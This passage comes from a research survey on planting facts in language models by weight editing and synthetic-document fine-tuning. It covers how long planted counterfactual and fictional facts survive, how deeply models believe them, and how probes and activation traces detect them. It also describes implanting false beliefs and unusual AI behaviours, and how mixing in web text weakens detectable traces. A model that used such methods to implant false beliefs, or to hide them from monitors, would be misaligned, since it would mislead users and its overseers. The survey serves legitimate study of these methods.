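In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested many more combinations of models, editing methods and later training, 254 in all. They applied as many as 10,000 edits to each model, using MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND. AlphaEdit restricts its weight changes to directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses, and MEND, like MALMEN, relies on a separate trained network. They then fine-tuned the models on commonsense reasoning questions or on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts.

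The table shows the percentage of successful edits for 1,000 edits from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, before and after fine-tuning on the commonsense questions.

| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
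| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Most edits became less successful after further training, but the choice of model mattered as much as the choice of method. Full fine-tuning hardly affected the edits in GPT-J but removed most of those in Llama 2. Edits made with AlphaEdit usually weakened more than those made with MEMIT, though the two methods did not differ with 1,000 edits to GPT-J. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the directions AlphaEdit uses are vulnerable because later training can change them without affecting the loss it is minimizing.

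MEMIT's apparent advantage on Llama 2 should be treated with caution, because only about half of its edits had worked before fine-tuning, and those may have been the easier ones. With 100 edits, the two methods started closer together, and AlphaEdit still lost more after LoRA training, falling from 93.3% to 58.0% while MEMIT fell from 86.0% to 76.3%. MEND's success rate on Llama 2 fell from 71.2% to 53.0% after training with a variant of LoRA. On CounterFact, under 1% of MEND's edits worked before fine-tuning, so there were almost none to lose.

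Cheng and colleagues also introduced the *edit flip ratio*, which follows individual edits:

flip ratio = edits that worked before fine-tuning and fail afterwards / edits that worked before fine-tuning

This measure is useful in principle because gains on some edits can hide losses on others. The highest reported value is 25.3%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J followed by LoRA training.

The published flip ratios don't fit the success rates. With 10,000 MEMIT edits from CounterFact, GPT-J's success rate was 99.1% and fell by less than 5 points, yet the reported flip ratio is 22.4%. If 22.4% of the working edits had failed, the success rate would have fallen to about 78% or lower, even if the fewer than 1% of edits that hadn't worked at first had all started working. In another case, the success rate fell by 66 points, but the flip ratio is zero. The two measures may have used different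 criteria for success. The success rates are the safer evidence until someone explains the discrepancy.

The benchmarks also differ in what counts as survival, since zsRE requires the model to rank the new answer first, while CounterFact only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. After 1.2 epochs, the Windows Mobile edit would pass the CounterFact test because Apple, at 0.049, was still more probable than Microsoft, even though the model's answer was Intel. CounterFact can therefore count drift to a third answer as success, so its scores may overstate how well counterfactual facts last.

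After fine-tuning, some edited answers reverted to the original and others drifted to a third answer. One edit changed the country of origin of the television programme *Savdhaan India* from India to Poland, and fine-tuning brought India back. Another changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and fine-tuning changed it to London. Cheng and colleagues noticed that the edits that survived tended to have common words as their new objects, such as "English" and "piano", while edits with rarer objects, such as "Lecanorales", were often lost. Experimenters should therefore match the frequency of the new objects when they compare two kinds of planted fact.

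### Edits that start working later

Cheng and colleagues report four exceptions in which the edits held up or improved. For example, success on the 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL rose by 3.4 points after full fine-tuning. Some edits that had failed began to work. After a batch of edits, one model gave Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as "United States", but after fine-tuning it gave the planted answer, "English".

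Their explanation is that edits in the same batch interfere with each other. One edit may raise the probability of "English" while another, which teaches "Russian" for someone else, lowers it. If fine-tuning removes the second edit, the first can take effect. An experimenter who plants many facts at once could mistake this effect for a fact growing stronger over time.

Fine-tuning on HotpotQA generally removed more edits than fine-tuning on commonsense questions, by as much as 14 points. Cheng and colleagues think that training data rich in knowledge may damage edits more. Some of the difference could come from the model relearning the old answers, since HotpotQA covers 97,900 entities and some of its text may state those answers. Repeating the test without any text about the edited subjects would show how much of the difference comes from relearning.

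Cheng and colleagues' freezing results conflict with those of Wen and Zhang. After 1,000 CounterFact edits made with AlphaEdit, fine-tuning all of Llama 2's layers lowered edit success from 100% to 90.6%. Fine-tuning only the edited layers lowered it to 57.8%, and fine-tuning only the other layers lowered it to 60.3%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that each layer has to change more when fewer layers can change. Wen and Zhang's edits each changed a single early layer, and the edits survived best when only the last few layers were trained. Avoiding the edited layers may therefore help only in some setups.

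### Contradictions that lasted longer

Contradicting facts seemed fragile in the editing experiments, but Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) found almost the reverse in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, which preceded their project on leakage. They planted facts by ordinary training in PaLM-8B, a Google model with 8 billion parameters, while fine-tuning it on instructions and responses.

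The researchers first trained a model on false facts from CounterFact, repeating each one 100 times. The model still gave the planted answers thousands of steps after the last exposure. The researchers then wrote five short texts that conflicted with common knowledge, each with four to six unusual keywords. In one, mammals come from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago on a space toilet. They mixed 200 phrasings of each text into the fine-tuning data, then continued training without them.

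Each text also had a plausible version and a scrambled version with the same keywords. The plausible version of the Uranus text says that mammals originated on Earth and includes a complaint that a spaceship has only one toilet. The model still predicted keywords from the conflicting texts after 10,000 steps, but forgot those from the plausible and scrambled versions much sooner.

Even after only ten exposures to a conflicting text, a model still retained some of its keywords 10,000 steps later. Forgetting was fast at first and then seemed to level off, though the logarithmic decline that Chang and colleagues measured would also look almost flat by then. Memory of conflicting texts persisted in PaLM models with 128 million to 24 billion parameters and in Gemma-2B.

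Five texts are a very small sample. The plausible ones describe ordinary sheep, sponges and hiccups rather than invented entities, so the experiment doesn't compare counterfactual facts with fictional ones. The conflicting texts aren't standard counterfactual facts either. The claim about the origin of mammals has a clear old object, "Earth", but the claim that neurons turn cyan has no obvious one.

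The paired texts also differ in how distinctive their wording is, not only in plausibility. Sun and colleagues gave the model the words before each keyword and checked whether it predicted the keyword next. An opening about mammals and Uranus is a distinctive cue because little other text resembles it. An opening about animals on a farm could lead to "sheep", "cows" or "pigs", so the model might miss the keyword after only a small drop in its probability. The conflicting texts may have lasted because their wording was unusual, and contradiction may have contributed little.

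### How both findings can hold

Wen and Zhang found that edited contradictions survived worse than natural facts, while Sun and colleagues found that trained contradictions survived better than other newly trained texts. Because the baselines differ, both findings could be true of one model if natural facts last longest, strange new facts come next and unremarkable new facts disappear first.

The method of injection probably matters more. Both groups used CounterFact, so the facts can't explain why the planted answers faded quickly in one study and lasted for thousands of steps in the other. ROME makes a precise change to one weight matrix, while Sun and colleagues repeated each fact 100 times during training that could adjust the whole network. For the longer texts, they also used up to 200 phrasings, which may have linked the fact to more cues.

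The amount of later training is hard to compare between studies. Wen and Zhang trained for two epochs on 60,000 texts in batches of 256, which took about 470 updates. Sun and colleagues made 10,000 updates in batches of two, which covered about 20,000 examples. Their facts survived many more updates, but those updates involved far less text. Experimenters should report both the number of updates and the number of examples, since the number of updates alone is a poor measure of how much text the model was trained on.

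Sun and colleagues also propose an explanation for why planted facts survive further training. They added up the weight changes caused by a conflicting text and those caused by ordinary fine-tuning, then measured the cosine similarity between the two totals. This is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. The similarity was 0.003, compared with 0.88 for two successive blocks of training on the same text, so later training did little to reverse the changes that stored the fact.

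That can't be the whole explanation, because Cheng and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a similar finding. In their models, fine-tuning moved the internal activity in a direction almost unrelated to the edit, and they use this to explain why the edits disappeared. They measured activity rather than weights, but two large sets of changes will often be nearly unrelated by chance. A better test would measure how much the later weight changes alter the planted answer.

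### Twenty invented facts in sequence

If the number of phrasings explains survival, facts taught with varied text should outlast facts taught with one repeated sentence. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B two sets of twenty invented facts and found a large difference of this kind in both. The repeated statements gave each fact in two fixed formats, while the 24 varied examples included rewordings, questions and answers, and consequences of the fact.

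After training on the twentieth fact in the main set, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if it had learned them from repeated statements, and 46% if it had learned them from varied examples. With distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt, it answered 13% to 31% correctly, depending on the version.

A second experiment shows that varied phrasing helped in an unexpected way. O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others, independently varying the training text for the original fact and for the later facts. They repeated this with 24 original facts. The table gives accuracy on questions about the original fact after this training.

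| | Later facts taught by repeated statements | Later facts taught by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original fact taught by a repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Original fact taught by varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The wording of the original fact made no clear difference, but using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy by almost 38 percentage points. The 200 phrasings that Sun and colleagues used may therefore have mattered less than the diverse instructions and responses they trained on afterward. Experimenters need to pay as much attention to the text that follows the injection as to the text that plants the fact.

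O'Neill and colleagues point out that 24 steps on a single repeated sentence change the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples. Larger changes usually cause more forgetting, so part of the benefit of variety may come from smaller updates. Scaling the weight changes to equal size, as in the damage tests, would help separate the effect of variety itself from the effect of update size.

In 54 cases across three runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact by the end. O'Neill and colleagues measured the log-probability of a standard sentence stating the fact, which in these cases kept a median of 69% of its original gain. Of the wrong answers, 69% contained material from a fact that the model had learned later. Newer facts had apparently replaced the older ones in the model's answers, although the model retained much of what it had learned about the older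 ones.

The 69% may overstate how much of each fact remained. Twenty rounds of training on short, odd statements could make any similar statement more probable. Measuring the same gain for invented facts the model never saw would show how much of the gain is specific to the planted ones. The model also got worse in general, even with varied examples. Its average score on a small set of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following questions fell from 81% to 62%. But when O'Neill and colleagues put the planted facts in the prompt, the model answered 77% of the harder questions correctly, so general damage can't account for most of the forgetting.

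Most of these facts, like the one about Zorvathine, conflict with world knowledge, so the experiment can't measure how long neutral fictional facts last. Ordinary text about metals could push the model back towards the usual answer without mentioning Zorvathine. Teaching neutral and conflicting invented facts in the same sequence, with the same later text, would show whether a conflict with general knowledge makes the model forget a fact sooner, even when nobody has written about its subject.

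## Comparing planted facts with naturally acquired knowledge

A planted fact that survives further training can still be a poor guide to how models hold facts they learned naturally. Resemblance to natural knowledge is too vague to test directly, so it helps to split it into properties that an experimenter can check.

| Criterion | What to check for the violin claims |
|---|---|
| Starting probability | How likely "violin" was before the first exposure |
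| Links | How many other facts about the subject the model can already produce |
| Exposures | How many texts state the fact, how varied they are, and what share of the training text they make up |
| Competing text | How many texts give a different answer |
| Use in reasoning | Whether answers change on questions that depend on the fact without mentioning it |
| Internal representation | Whether a probe can tell the planted fact from natural ones |

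A fact's starting probability, links and competing text depend mostly on which fact the experimenter picks, while its exposures depend on the training. How the model uses the fact in reasoning and represents it internally could depend on either the choice of fact or the training, so these outcomes are the hardest to interpret.

### How models learn facts that nobody planted

Naturally acquired knowledge is difficult to study because text rarely refers to anything by one fixed name. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses documents that call the football team "Buffalo" or "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) therefore labelled both direct and indirect mentions of about seven million entities in English Wikipedia. They trained twelve models on the labelled text, the largest with a billion parameters, so they could look up which entities appeared together in the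 training data at any step.

They tested the largest model every 20,000 steps on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. For each interval between tests, they counted the chunks of text that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a question. The model learned 8% of the facts with 1 to 10 such chunks and forgot 5.2% of those with more than 1,000.

Those two numbers measure different things, so they don't show that rare facts are easier to learn. Learning and forgetting both became more common as facts appeared more often, and the model gained more overall on frequent facts. But a model can forget even a very frequent fact while it still appears in the training text, which makes natural knowledge less stable than one might expect. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also reports that frequent facts are easier to recall, a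 pattern that appears early in pretraining.

Explicit naming mattered as well as frequency. For facts with more than 1,000 chunks, the questions the model got right tended to be those where the text named the subject and answer explicitly instead of using a pronoun or description. A planted sentence that always gives the full name may therefore be easier to learn from than ordinary text.

LMEnt is a good baseline for how often a model sees a fact in training, but a poor one for text that contradicts the fact, because Gottesman and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly for its lack of contradictions. Their count of exposures is also only a proxy, since a chunk can mention both France and Paris without saying that Paris is the capital of France.

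Even very frequent facts make up a tiny share of natural text. An interval of 20,000 training steps covers roughly 1.9 million chunks of text, so a fact that appears in 1,000 of them is in about one of every 1,900. When researchers plant a fact by fine-tuning, it often appears in half or all of the fine-tuning documents.

### Scoring the three kinds of fact

The table scores each kind of fact on the criteria that depend mostly on the choice of fact.

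| | Fictional | Counterfactual | Unknown real |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting probability** | Good: near the average for the relation | Poor: far behind a strong rival | Mixed: from no idea to a confident wrong answer |
| **Links** | Poor, unless the experimenter plants them too | Mixed: plenty, but many support the old answer | Good for familiar subjects, poor for obscure ones |
| **Competing text** | Good: usually none, as for many rare facts | Poor: a lot, nearly all of it against the new answer | Good: other text mostly agrees |

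### Fictional facts and first meetings

The best argument for using fictional facts is that models acquire most knowledge without already having an answer to replace. Before a model had read anything about Hendrix, it knew as little about which instrument he played as it now knows about the fictional musician Haskett. Teaching it about Haskett recreates that situation, because the model has only a weak expectation about musicians in general and no specific answer to replace.

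Invented subjects also let the experimenter control how often a model sees a fact. *The Future of Facts* uses them because the prevalence of a real fact is hard to estimate even with full access to the training data. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) tested this control by looking up names in the Pile, an open collection of training text. Real entities appeared a median of 112 to 1,989 times, depending on the relation, and invented ones 0 to 2 times. This check is impossible when the training data is closed, and *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that some of its invented names may have appeared in pretraining even though it screened them against lists of real names.

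An invented entity still has some links to what a model already knows. *SynthWorlds* (2025), which builds matching real and invented worlds, turns the University of Toronto into the University of Grandvale. A model can still apply everything it has learned about universities in general, but it has no knowledge of this particular one.

Language models seem to learn new facts more easily when those facts extend knowledge already in the model. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of GPT-2, Llama and Phi models on fictional biographies, comparing completely new knowledge with new facts that extended existing knowledge. Throughout training, the correct answer was more often among the model's top ten predictions for the facts that extended existing knowledge. Planting a fictional fact about an unfamiliar person therefore reasonably approximates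 how a model first learns about someone, but not how it learns further facts about a person it has already learned about.

An experimenter can supply some links by first teaching the model where Haskett was born and who taught him. Kirchenbauer and colleagues invented whole events, which supply many links among the people and places in them. Links to the real world still run in only one direction. A planted document can say that Haskett was born in Leeds, but the model's other training documents about Leeds don't mention him.

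The other reply is that the model learns a planted fact after pretraining has shaped it. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six similar datasets about named entities, one after another. A probe of the model's internal activity could then distinguish entities learned early from those learned late with about 90% accuracy, even for entities not used to train the probe. A probe that separates Haskett from Hendrix may therefore be detecting only that the model learned about Haskett later.

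This objection applies equally to counterfactual facts and unknown real facts if the experimenter plants them at the same point. Models can also learn facts late in ordinary training. The largest LMEnt model, for example, learned the highest share of facts in its last 20,000 steps. Inserting the facts during pretraining, as Chang and colleagues did, removes much of the problem.

A less obvious difficulty is that models can be good at recognizing invented names. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, asked Qwen3-8B whether various things were real or fictional. It gave invented ones, such as the Ondari River and the engineer Nadia Kolvenrust, an average probability of 0.008 of being real, compared with 0.946 for real things of the same types. When a model first encounters an obscure real person in pretraining, it presumably gives that person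 a higher probability of being real than it gives invented ones. An experimenter can run the same test on Haskett and replace him if the model gives him a much lower probability of being real than it gives obscure real musicians.

### Counterfactual facts and revisions

Contradiction is also a normal part of learning from text. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) points out that pretraining text contains errors, rumours and conflicting accounts, and that the training rule raises the probability of all of it without regard to source or date. Facts also change, as when a country gets a new president or when astronomers reclassified Pluto as a dwarf planet in 2006. A model that could learn only about subjects it had no prior knowledge of would soon be out of date, so experiments on overwriting study a kind of learning that models also need outside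 experiments.

Counterfactual facts don't closely resemble either revisions or errors. Real revisions are usually true and dated, and the old statement remains true of its time. "Pluto was classified as a planet in 1990" is still correct, so the model has to add a date to the old fact instead of discarding it. Text about a revision also tends to mention the old answer and explain the change. The counterfactual claim that Hendrix's main instrument was the violin has no date or explanation, and it contradicts a great deal of text about him.

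Real errors usually compete with correct statements from the start of training. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reproduces this on a small scale, with training text in which each problem appears once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would prefer the correct answer half the time. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred it 59.0% of the time, while models with 3.5 to 26 million did no better than chance. Competing text can therefore leave a model with little preference for either answer. Most counterfactual injections instead teach the correct answer throughout pretraining and then teach only the wrong one.

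The order probably matters, judging from another LMEnt experiment. Gottesman and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether it continued with "Rome". After 10,000 training steps, it repeated the false answer in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on how often the entities had appeared together. After about one pass through the data, it did so much less when the subject and the true answer often appeared together. The experiment tested prompting rather than training, but it suggests that a model learns an error early in training much more easily than a finished model learns a planted counterfactual fact.

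Training on a mix of true and false versions of a fact, as Churina and colleagues did, more closely resembles how models normally encounter errors. To imitate a fact that changes over time, the experimenter can plant a dated change, such as a real orchestra appointing a new conductor in a given month, and then ask who held the post before and after it. A model that gives the new name for both periods has overwritten the old fact when it should have kept both.

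### Unknown real facts

True facts that the model doesn't know seem to avoid both sets of problems. They are about things that exist, they agree with other documents, and planting them doesn't teach the model anything false.

A model that can't answer a question about a fact may have learned the fact and then forgotten it. Models forget even frequent facts during pretraining, so some "unknown" facts will be ones that the model could produce at an earlier checkpoint, and teaching those is closer to restoring a forgotten fact than adding a new one. Selecting facts that the model fails to produce also favours facts that are rare or unclearly expressed in the training text. These may be hard to learn for the same reasons that the model missed them the first time.

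The experimenter can't assign the answers at random for real facts either. Haskett is invented, so he can play the violin in one run and the cello in the next, but Camilla Urso was a real violinist and her instrument can't be changed. Events after the model's training data ends are the safest choice, because the model can't have learned and forgotten them.

### How deeply a model believes a planted fact

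With either kind of planted fact, the model may only be repeating it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) presents the most thorough test of whether the model does more. The paper measures *belief depth* in three ways: whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the fact resembles its activity for true facts.

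Slocum and colleagues planted the false claim that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To test whether the model used this claim in reasoning, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The claim affects the budget only through several steps, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. To test robustness, they told the model that someone had just trained it on something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

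The researchers planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, in four classes that differed in plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them. Others were false accounts of recent events that the data covered, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league. "Subtle" claims were technical falsehoods, for example that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane. "Egregious" claims contradicted basic knowledge, for example that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

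| Method | Exposures | Use in reasoning | When challenged | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the claim in the prompt | None in training | Good | Poor | Resembles true statements on a simple probe only |
| Editing the weights with AlphaEdit | Short single-sentence edits | Poor | Poor | Distinct from true statements |
| Synthetic document fine-tuning | 40,000 varied documents | Good, except for some egregious claims | Good, except for some egregious claims | Like true statements for the most plausible claims |

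Editing did poorly partly because the planted material didn't suit it. Slocum and colleagues planted detailed stories, and they had to break each one into short statements to use AlphaEdit. Using more rewordings of each statement didn't help. Editing methods were built for triples like the one about Darrieux's mother tongue, and might do better on those.

Plausibility mattered a lot even when the training was the same. A model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly marked it as false when asked to check a text containing it. On most tests, the probability the original model gave the false answer explained around 60% of the variation in how well the claim was planted. The model's 1-to-10 rating of the claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor. Recording starting probabilities therefore helps predict how deeply a claim will be planted, as well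 as how quickly the model will learn it.

For the claims about events after the cutoff, Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and planted versions in which they hadn't happened. The original model already rated many of these false versions as likely, so high scores in this class partly reflect the model's existing tendencies.

### What a probe can and cannot detect

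The results depend on the probe. A standard probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, mostly classified the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except when the planted claims were egregiously false.

For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model with the same kind of documents, and added 20 true facts that they had not planted. They then trained probes specifically to pick out the planted falsehoods, holding out one topic at a time for testing. These *adversarial probes* caught most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

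This test is informative because the planted claims include true ones. Without them, a probe could succeed by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents or arrived late, as in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. When Slocum and colleagues removed the planted true claims from the probe's training data, the probe detected more of the false accounts of earlier events. This suggests that late or synthetic training leaves a detectable trace in addition to any left by falsehood.

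Even the stricter probe may respond to more than falsehood. It relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal something is, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than web text does. Documents that present a claim as startling may teach the model that the claim is startling. Slocum and colleagues seem right to point out that a difference in representation does not prove disbelief.

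### Traces of narrow training

Some differences between planted and natural facts are unrelated to their content. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They ran both versions on random web text and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens. Translating this difference into words often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", although the web text had nothing to do with food.

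The study covered 33 models, 20 of which had learned false facts. The rest had learned to do other things, such as give risky financial advice or keep a word secret in a guessing game. An AI agent that could see the traces and ask each model five questions identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the traces did so in 39% of cases, even with fifty questions.

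The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by making text about baking slightly more likely in every context. Minder and colleagues tested this by resetting the model's activity along the trace's direction to its value in the original model. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. The Qwen and Llama models got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the cause is overfitting, but the Gemma model did not, and resetting almost any direction in it did some harm.

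Adding one unrelated web document for every ten fine-tuning documents substantially weakened the traces, as expected if narrowness is the cause. With equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, the traces almost disappeared at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This loss was smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models.

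Planted and natural facts should therefore also be compared by the share of training text that contains them. Slocum and colleagues mixed in as much web text as synthetic text, and their models still mentioned the planted subject a little too often. A natural fact found in one chunk out of 1,900 is unlikely to have this effect.

### The same false facts in the prompt and in the weights

Sutradhar and Roger compared models each trained on one false fact with models given the fact only in the prompt. They also built a hybrid by training Qwen3-8B on documents about many different false facts, with each document's fact marked by a tag in the prompt, and then putting a new false fact in the tag. They counted an answer as a belief only if the model used the fact without naming the prompt as its source.

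The original model almost never passed. When it went along with a false fact in the prompt, its answers usually stated where the fact had come from. On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the hybrid came close to the individually trained models, except on facts dated after the end of the training data. Sutradhar and Roger think that the model has no memory of such events and so attributes them to the prompt. Slocum and colleagues found that facts dated after the training data were among the easiest to plant with synthetic documents. So a lack of prior knowledge can make a fact easier to plant through training but harder to pass off as knowledge the model already had.

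They also looked for signs of internal disbelief by translating the activity in the model's middle layers into words and counting those that mean "false" or "wrong". Just after reading a false fact in the prompt, the original model scored 0.534, compared with 0.007 for a true one. A model trained on that false fact scored 0.006, but trained models scored 0.324 on false facts that other models had learned. So training changed a model's response to the claim it learned much more than its response to false claims in general.

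The hybrid scored only 0.013 on the internal readout, yet it kept to the false fact through two rounds of pushback in just 47% of conversations. The readout also did not predict which facts would hold, with a correlation of about 0.03. A model can evidently give way when someone disagrees even if it shows no internal sign of disbelief, so the readout cannot replace testing the model with pushback.

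### Separating the fact from the training

Comparisons that change one thing at a time show where the differences come from. Slocum and colleagues kept the method the same and varied the plausibility of the claim, and egregious claims did worse both under challenge and on the probes. This is good evidence that the fact itself matters, though the documents for an egregious claim also had more to explain away.

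Other comparisons hold the fact constant and vary the training. Slocum and colleagues always trained on 40,000 documents but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. Greater variety hardly changed how the model answered direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in reasoning. A counterfactual fact taught in one sentence and a fictional fact taught through varied documents would therefore differ in how deeply the model learned them, even if contradiction had no effect.

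The stage of training also matters. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained models on synthetic documents that described unusual AI behaviours and mentioned invented companies. They trained either the finished chat model or its earlier version, which had only been pretrained. In the second case, they then added the resulting weight changes to the finished model, a technique they call *grafting*. With the same documents, both methods made Qwen3-14B accept the invented companies as real.

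Training the finished model directly and grafting had different effects on names that the documents never mentioned. The original model gave real things a probability of being real that was 87 percentage points higher than for made-up ones. Direct training cut this gap to 31 points, while grafting cut it to 70. The model's probability that the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53% after direct training and to 18% after grafting. When the documents planted five false facts instead of the unusual behaviours, grafting avoided 73% of the increase for made-up names, but the model believed the false facts slightly less strongly.

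This drift particularly affects tests of fictional facts. A model may appear to have learned that Haskett exists when it has only become more likely to treat any unfamiliar name as real. In Sutradhar and Roger's individually trained models, the average probability assigned to invented things being real rose from 0.008 to 0.343, although the training documents didn't mention those things. Asking the same question about the fifty invented names used to set Haskett's baseline would show whether this had happened.

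None of these experiments runs the full set of belief tests on both a counterfactual fact and a matched fictional one. The set of four musicians would allow this. The experimenter would write varied documents about Hendrix, Haskett and Urso playing the violin, mix them into a much larger body of ordinary text, and train the model on it all before turning the model into a chatbot. Menuhin, whom the model already knows as a violinist, would be the comparison. With enough such sets, a probe that separates all three planted facts from the Menuhin fact is probably detecting the training, while one that separates only the Hendrix fact is more likely detecting the contradiction.

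## Choosing planted facts for a fact-tracing test

A fact-tracing test checks whether a method can find the documents from which a model learned a fact. After planting the violin claims, the experimenter gives the method a query, such as "The main instrument of Dorrel Haskett is the" with the answer "violin". The method ranks the training documents by how much they contributed to that answer, and the planted ones should come first. The kind of fact determines which other documents compete for the top ranks, since many ordinary documents affect the answer for Hendrix but none mention Haskett, who is invented.

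Two scores are common. *Recall@k* is the share of a fact's proponents that appear among the top k documents. *Mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) averages 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked proponent, so it is 1 if that proponent always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

### Gradients and shared words

Gradient-based tracing methods estimate how much training on a document d reduced the loss on a query q:

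influence(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

The two gradients describe how the document and the query would each change the weights, and the score is high when those changes are similar. H is the curvature of the training loss, or how quickly its gradient changes as the weights change. It is too large to compute for a language model, so methods either approximate it or leave it out, and leaving it out reduces the score to a dot product. Some methods also divide by the lengths of the gradients, giving a cosine similarity, so that a few documents with huge gradients don't dominate every ranking.

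The usual baseline is BM25, a search-engine formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. It does not use the language model.

The formula also explains why a fact the model has already learned is hard to trace, a problem Akyürek and colleagues call *saturation*. The cross-entropy gradient at an answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability, so it is close to zero for a fact the model has already learned. Screening the priors prevents this for all three kinds of fact.

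### Real and invented facts in FTRACE

Akyürek and colleagues built one test set from real facts and one from invented ones. The real set, FTRACE-TREx, uses sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, labeled with the facts they state. The researchers hid the subject or object of each fact to make 1.56 million training examples, and trained the model to fill the gap. The 31,479 queries are short template sentences with an average of 83 proponents each.

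The model was Google's multilingual mT5-base. The main results cover facts whose answer ranked outside the model's top three before fine-tuning and first afterwards. The model's pretraining text had included all of Wikipedia, so these real facts were unknown only in the sense that the model couldn't produce them.

FTRACE-Synth has 5,000 invented entities and 50,000 facts that relate them at random. Each entity has four interchangeable names (for example, "entity-4", "4-entity", "entity-IV" and "IV-entity"), and the relations have paraphrases too, which makes word matching harder. The table gives the MRR for the fine-tuned model on both sets.

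| Method | FTRACE-TREx | FTRACE-Synth |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.877 |
| Gradients (TracIn) | 0.486 | 1.000 |
| Similarity of internal activity | 0.643 | 0.996 |
| Any document with the right answer | 0.145 | 0.365 |

BM25 scored highest on real facts but not on invented ones. Scoring every document with the other two methods would have taken too much compute, so they only reordered a shortlist of all the true proponents, BM25's top 100, 100 documents with the same answer and 100 random ones. Their scores are upper limits because the shortlist included every true proponent.

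We can't tell how much of the reversal comes from the facts being new, because the invented set also has less overlap in wording. Some evidence suggests that novelty matters. On the real facts, TracIn did better with gradients from pretraining (0.624) than with those from fine-tuning, as we would expect if the model had already partly learned those facts from Wikipedia.

A more serious problem is that the labels for real facts appear to miss many of the documents a model relies on. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, took 50 facts from FTRACE-TREx, deleted all 11,522 of their labelled proponents and fine-tuned a smaller mT5 again. Accuracy on those facts was 86% with nothing deleted and fell by only 9 percentage points. Deleting the same number of documents chosen by BM25 lowered it by 15 points. The best gradient-based selection lowered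 it by 46 points, although it contained just 28% of the labelled proponents, compared with 76% for BM25.

So the model was learning these answers largely from unlabelled documents. Some of these documents probably taught it what kind of answer a relation takes, since accuracy on other facts with the same relations also fell, by 14 points. BM25's win on FTRACE-TREx therefore shows that it is good at finding sentences that state a fact, which is a different skill from finding the documents the model's answer depends on.

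### Swapped entities in DATE-LM

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argued that BM25 did well on FTRACE because queries and proponents share so many words. When they reran a version of the real-fact test on Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 reached a Recall@50 of 0.866 and the best gradient method reached 0.257. They then built a counterfactual test from the data Meng and colleagues published with ROME.

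They chose 20 answers, such as Italy and Microsoft, and replaced each with a false answer in half of its training examples. For example, "Caciocavallo was created in the country of" ends with "Canada" instead of "Italy". (The paper's list of swaps has this pair the other way round.) The other half of the examples kept the true answer, and 3,000 unrelated facts brought the total to 5,473 examples.

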